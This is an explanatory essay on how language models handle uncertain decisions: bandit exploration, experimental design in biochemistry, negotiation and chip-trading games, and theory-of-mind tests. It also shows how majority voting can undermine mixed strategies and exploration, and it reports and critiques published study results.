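In those gambles the record was already complete, but often a decision-maker has to create it by choosing. The standard model is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player has a fixed number of plays on several machines with unknown win rates. Each play can earn money and also gives information, so the player must divide the plays between the machine that looks best (exploiting) and machines that might be better (exploring).

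Suppose one machine wins 65% of the time, another wins 30%, and the player has 25 plays. Always choosing the better machine would win about 16 times, and choosing at random about 12. If the player tries each machine once and then always picks the one with the higher win rate so far, there is a 10.5% chance (0.35 × 0.30) that the better machine loses its trial and the worse one wins. The player then never returns to the better machine, because its win rate stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. Over the remaining 23 plays, the player wins about eight fewer times on average than by choosing the better machine.

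Good strategies avoid this trap by sometimes trying the option that looks worse. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible win rates for each machine, draws one rate at random from each range, and plays the machine with the higher draw. After the unlucky start above, with no prior information about either machine, it would have a one-in-six chance of returning to the good one on the next play.

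*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open-weight models in this situation. After each choice, the model was told only whether it had won a prize. Qwen3-4B chose the best machine 89.2% of the time, while Thompson sampling chose it 51.1% of the time and the other three models between 25.4% and 37.5%. Those three included the larger Qwen3-8B, whose low score Lim and colleagues attribute to "overthinking".

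The experiment gives little support for that explanation, because the prompts asked for a machine number and allowed no written reasoning. The scores are also hard to trust. Qwen3-4B reportedly won 11,150 prizes in 12,500 plays, or 89.2%, but the better machine would yield only 8,125 on average, so the column apparently counts choices of the best machine. Random choice picked the best machine 31.8% of the time, which is too low for two machines but fits an average over games with two to five, so the models and the baselines may not have played the same games.

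Larger models learn well when they have few options and many plays. Li and colleagues tested five models on a task with four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run, and all five beat the human players. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no built-in reasoning, had the highest median score, and o4-mini had the steadiest results. Li and colleagues did not test any model with reasoning both on and off.

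Scientific experiments are harder because the options far outnumber the trials. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven such searches. In one, a model could test 50 of 1,728 possible recipes for a chemical reaction, in ten batches of five. After each batch it saw the results, taken from published measurements. The models ran without reasoning, with reasoning, and with reasoning plus a statistical tool that estimated how uncertain the result of each untested recipe was.

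The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but their choices stayed close to recipes they had already seen. With reasoning on, their recipes differed less from past ones than those of any comparison method except one that changes a single ingredient of the best recipe so far. How strongly the models favoured exploring in a trace did not correlate with how new or rare the chosen recipes were, and correlated only weakly with how much of the search space they covered.

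Reasoning strengthened this habit, as measured by distance from past recipes. But the models without reasoning were at least as cautious when measured by how uncertain the outcome of each choice was, so it is safer to conclude only that reasoning did not fix the problem. An explicit instruction to explore did not help either. A call cost about 2.4 cents across all the runs, so the tokens would cost little compared with real laboratory work. The loss comes from using the experiments badly.

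Akke and colleagues traced the habit to the list of past results in the prompt. When they removed the list and let the model learn about the data only through the tool, it explored about as widely as Thompson sampling. They could not establish whether this found better recipes, since wide exploration helps on some problems and wastes trials on others. No set-up beat the best statistical method on average, though the models beat it on two of the seven problems.

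Reasoning did help Claude Haiku 5.5 with the laboratory decisions that Barazandeh and colleagues simulated, but that model judged one sample at a time. The models in the later study went wrong when they had to pick a few experiments out of thousands.

### Bargaining over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it at $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and earn nothing if they fail to agree.

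The joint gain depends only on the quantity, because the payment moves money from one side to the other. At the best quantity it is about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low, or $1,560 on average. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations. The table shows the share of the joint gain they achieved, before and after discounting for delay. Liang and Xu multiply each side's profit by a discount factor once for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three keeps 81% of its value, and with 0.4 it keeps only 16%.

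| | Rounds | Share of joint gain | Share after discounting for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical benchmark | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% |

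Without discounting for delay, flagship models are worth roughly $120 more per negotiation than baseline models. A negotiation that used 20,000 output tokens at $40 per million would cost 80 cents, far less than that gain. With discounting, the flagship models lose their lead because they take longer to agree.

Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort instead made talks shorter, and the discounted share rose by about six points from low to medium effort. The change from medium to high was too small to distinguish from chance. The change in the undiscounted share was also indistinguishable from chance, but that is a weak reason to dismiss it, because 240 negotiations at each level may be too few to detect a one-point gain. Such a gain would be worth about $16 per negotiation, far more than the tokens cost.

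The value of faster agreement depends on how much delay matters. A round between two models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discount as a stress test. Shorter talks could save real money for a firm that needs a person to approve each round, but they save almost nothing for one that lets the agents run unattended.

Much of the baseline models' shortfall came from two older models without built-in reasoning. One side took a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, although the prompt told both sides to refuse such deals. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third baseline model, which can reason but is also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In 79% of the losing deals, the buyer paid more than the goods would bring in. Working out that revenue requires a calculation under uncertain demand, which reasoning usually helps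 with. Ordinary software could also check it with almost no computation, and Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models.

The joint gain also doesn't show each side's share, which is what most users care about. When GPT-5-mini sold to a copy of itself, the buyer got 41.9% of the gain. When the buyer was GPT-5.2, it got 52.3%, a difference of perhaps $160. The effect of reasoning effort on that share is unclear, because both sides always used the same effort setting when GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself. To find out whether paying for higher effort increases its own share, a firm needs a test in which only one side reasons more.

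Scores from such self-play can mislead. At a higher retail price of $120, GPT-4o-mini buyers earned $2,782 on average and GPT-5.2 buyers only $2,059, even counting failed deals. But each buyer faced a seller running its own model, and GPT-4o-mini is probably the weaker seller. GPT-4o-mini pairs realised 79.2% of the joint gain, and GPT-5.2 pairs realised 97.6%.

Stronger models also keep some human-like habits. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found that the first price in a negotiation strongly predicted the last one, with a correlation of about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not all of the correlation is error, since a first offer can carry useful information, but it makes the opening message a sensible place to spend extra tokens.

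### Drafting several offers and choosing one

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, tested one way of using extra tokens. Three players trade coloured chips, and each player values the colours differently. If one values a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, a trade can create 70 cents of joint gain. Each player makes three proposals, which the other two accept or refuse. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program, and each group contained only one kind of player.

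In the refined version of the model agents, one call drafted three trades and a second call picked the best, which takes about four times as much text as a single proposal. The table gives the share of the largest possible joint gain.

| | 2 chip colours | 3 chip colours | 4 chip colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, draft three and pick | 68% | 64% | 58% |
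| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, draft three and pick | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Statistical program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Of the six changes, only Gemini's fall with four colours was statistically significant. This resembles Mirzaei's finding that small models choose badly among their own solutions. The result doesn't show whether reasoning helps, since every prompt asked for a few sentences of it. The two models also date from 2024.

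The statistical program estimated what each chip was worth to the others, updated its estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit. Its offers were often refused, but it still did best. In the three-colour game, its accepted offers earned it $3.17 on average, against $1.21 for people and 44 cents for GPT-4o, which tended to give away more chips than it asked for. Such offers kept trade going among copies of GPT-4o. An agent that made them to a harder bargainer would probably give up most of the gain, but the study could not test this because it never mixed the groups.

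### Cooperation and reading other people's minds

In a trade, both sides gain from a good deal. Other games set a player's own gain against the group's, and in those games, better calculation could reduce economic efficiency. The usual example is the public-goods game, in which four players hold $10 each, and an organiser doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. The group ends with $80 if everyone contributes everything and $40 if nobody contributes. But each dollar a player contributes returns only 50 cents to that player, so someone who calculates only their own payoff keeps the money.

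A model that becomes better at maximising its own payoff, as the reasoning models did in the gambles, might therefore contribute less. Or it might keep contributing if it reasons that the others will stop once it gives less. The gambling and supply-contract results can't show which would happen, because neither task puts a player's gain in conflict with the group's in this way.

Cooperation and bargaining both depend on guessing what other people know and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Tests of this ability have answer keys. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models on three of them. HiToM asks about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the pumpkin is. ToMATO asks about the mental states of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, emotions and intentions.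 The fairest comparison is between two Qwen models that ran the same weights with reasoning off and on.

| Accuracy | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Higher effort settings did not help the reasoning models either. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest, while effort made almost no difference on ToMATO. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on hard social questions, and report that wrong answers tend to come with long replies.

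Cut-off replies may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Most replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where such a limit would cut a reply off. A reply that stops before its answer counts as wrong, and higher effort makes that more likely. When Qwen3-8B's reasoning was stopped at 1,500 tokens and it had to answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning. That increase is consistent with both explanations.

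Ordinary step-by-step prompting, which produces shorter reasoning, raised HiToM accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning off. In the main comparison, the same models scored 69.4% and 58.6% without the prompt, so several points of the gain may come from differences between runs. The gain is still larger than most that Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics and logic, perhaps because following who saw what in a story requires keeping track of many steps.

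Removing the multiple-choice options raised DeepSeek-R1's score on HiToM from 54.9% to 69.1%. Gong and colleagues found that, when options were present, the model often tried to justify each one in turn. Decision prompts usually list options too, so a user could ask the model what the other party knows and wants before showing the list, though a similar procedure did not help on the other two tests.

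### When a vote removes useful randomness

Majority voting has to be evaluated differently when choices have consequences instead of correct answers. Ge and colleagues sampled every choice ten times to measure frequencies, and Qian and colleagues had a model pick among drafts without counting votes, so neither experiment shows whether majority voting would have been worth its extra tokens.

Some uncertain decisions have one best option. If a user wants the higher average payoff, one gamble in each pair is the right choice, and a vote can help a model that usually picks it. But voting can fail when the model's choice depends on the order of the gambles. Suppose a model picks the better gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If both orders are equally common but each vote keeps one order throughout, a vote over 15 samples is right only 61% of the time, as in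 the earlier half-and-half workload. If the user swaps the order in every other sample, the order effects largely cancel, and the vote is right about 92% of the time.

Against an opponent, the best plan may be to choose among actions at random with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose a security firm has one guard for two warehouses, one holding $60,000 of goods and the other $40,000. A thief will raid one of them tonight and leaves with nothing if the guard is there. If the guard always protects the first warehouse, the thief takes $40,000 from the second. The firm does best by guarding the first with a 60% chance and the second with a 40% chance. The thief then expects 0.4 × $60,000 from the first or 0.6 × $40,000 from the second, which is $24,000 either way.

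If a model gives the right mix, choosing the first warehouse in 60% of its samples, a majority vote will choose that warehouse too often, and a thief can learn and exploit the pattern.

| Samples in each night's vote | Chance of guarding the first warehouse | Expected loss to a thief who knows the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $24,000 |
| 5 | 68% | $27,300 |
| 15 | 79% | $31,500 |
| Unlimited | 100% | $40,000 |

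The firm pays for 15 times as many tokens and loses $7,500 more. The same could happen in a negotiation. In the experiments by Ríos and colleagues, sellers with costs anywhere from 20 to 40 often opened at 50. A vote on the opening price would probably make 50 even more common, which would help a buyer who has met the agent before.

A majority vote removes exploration in the same way. After the unlucky start in the bandit example, Thompson sampling has a one-in-six chance of returning to the better machine. Following the majority of five such choices would lower that chance to 3.5%. With 15 choices it would be about 0.1%, so the player would be almost as likely to stay on the worse machine as one who never explores.

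A single sample may not follow the right mix either, because a model's sampling frequencies reflect its training and the wording of the prompt. It is safer to calculate the probabilities first and make the random draw separately. The 60% in the warehouse example has one right answer, so a chain of thought can calculate it and a vote can check it. A random-number generator can then choose the warehouse each night without using extra tokens. For exploration, a statistical program can keep the estimates and make the random draw, while the model supplies subject knowledge.
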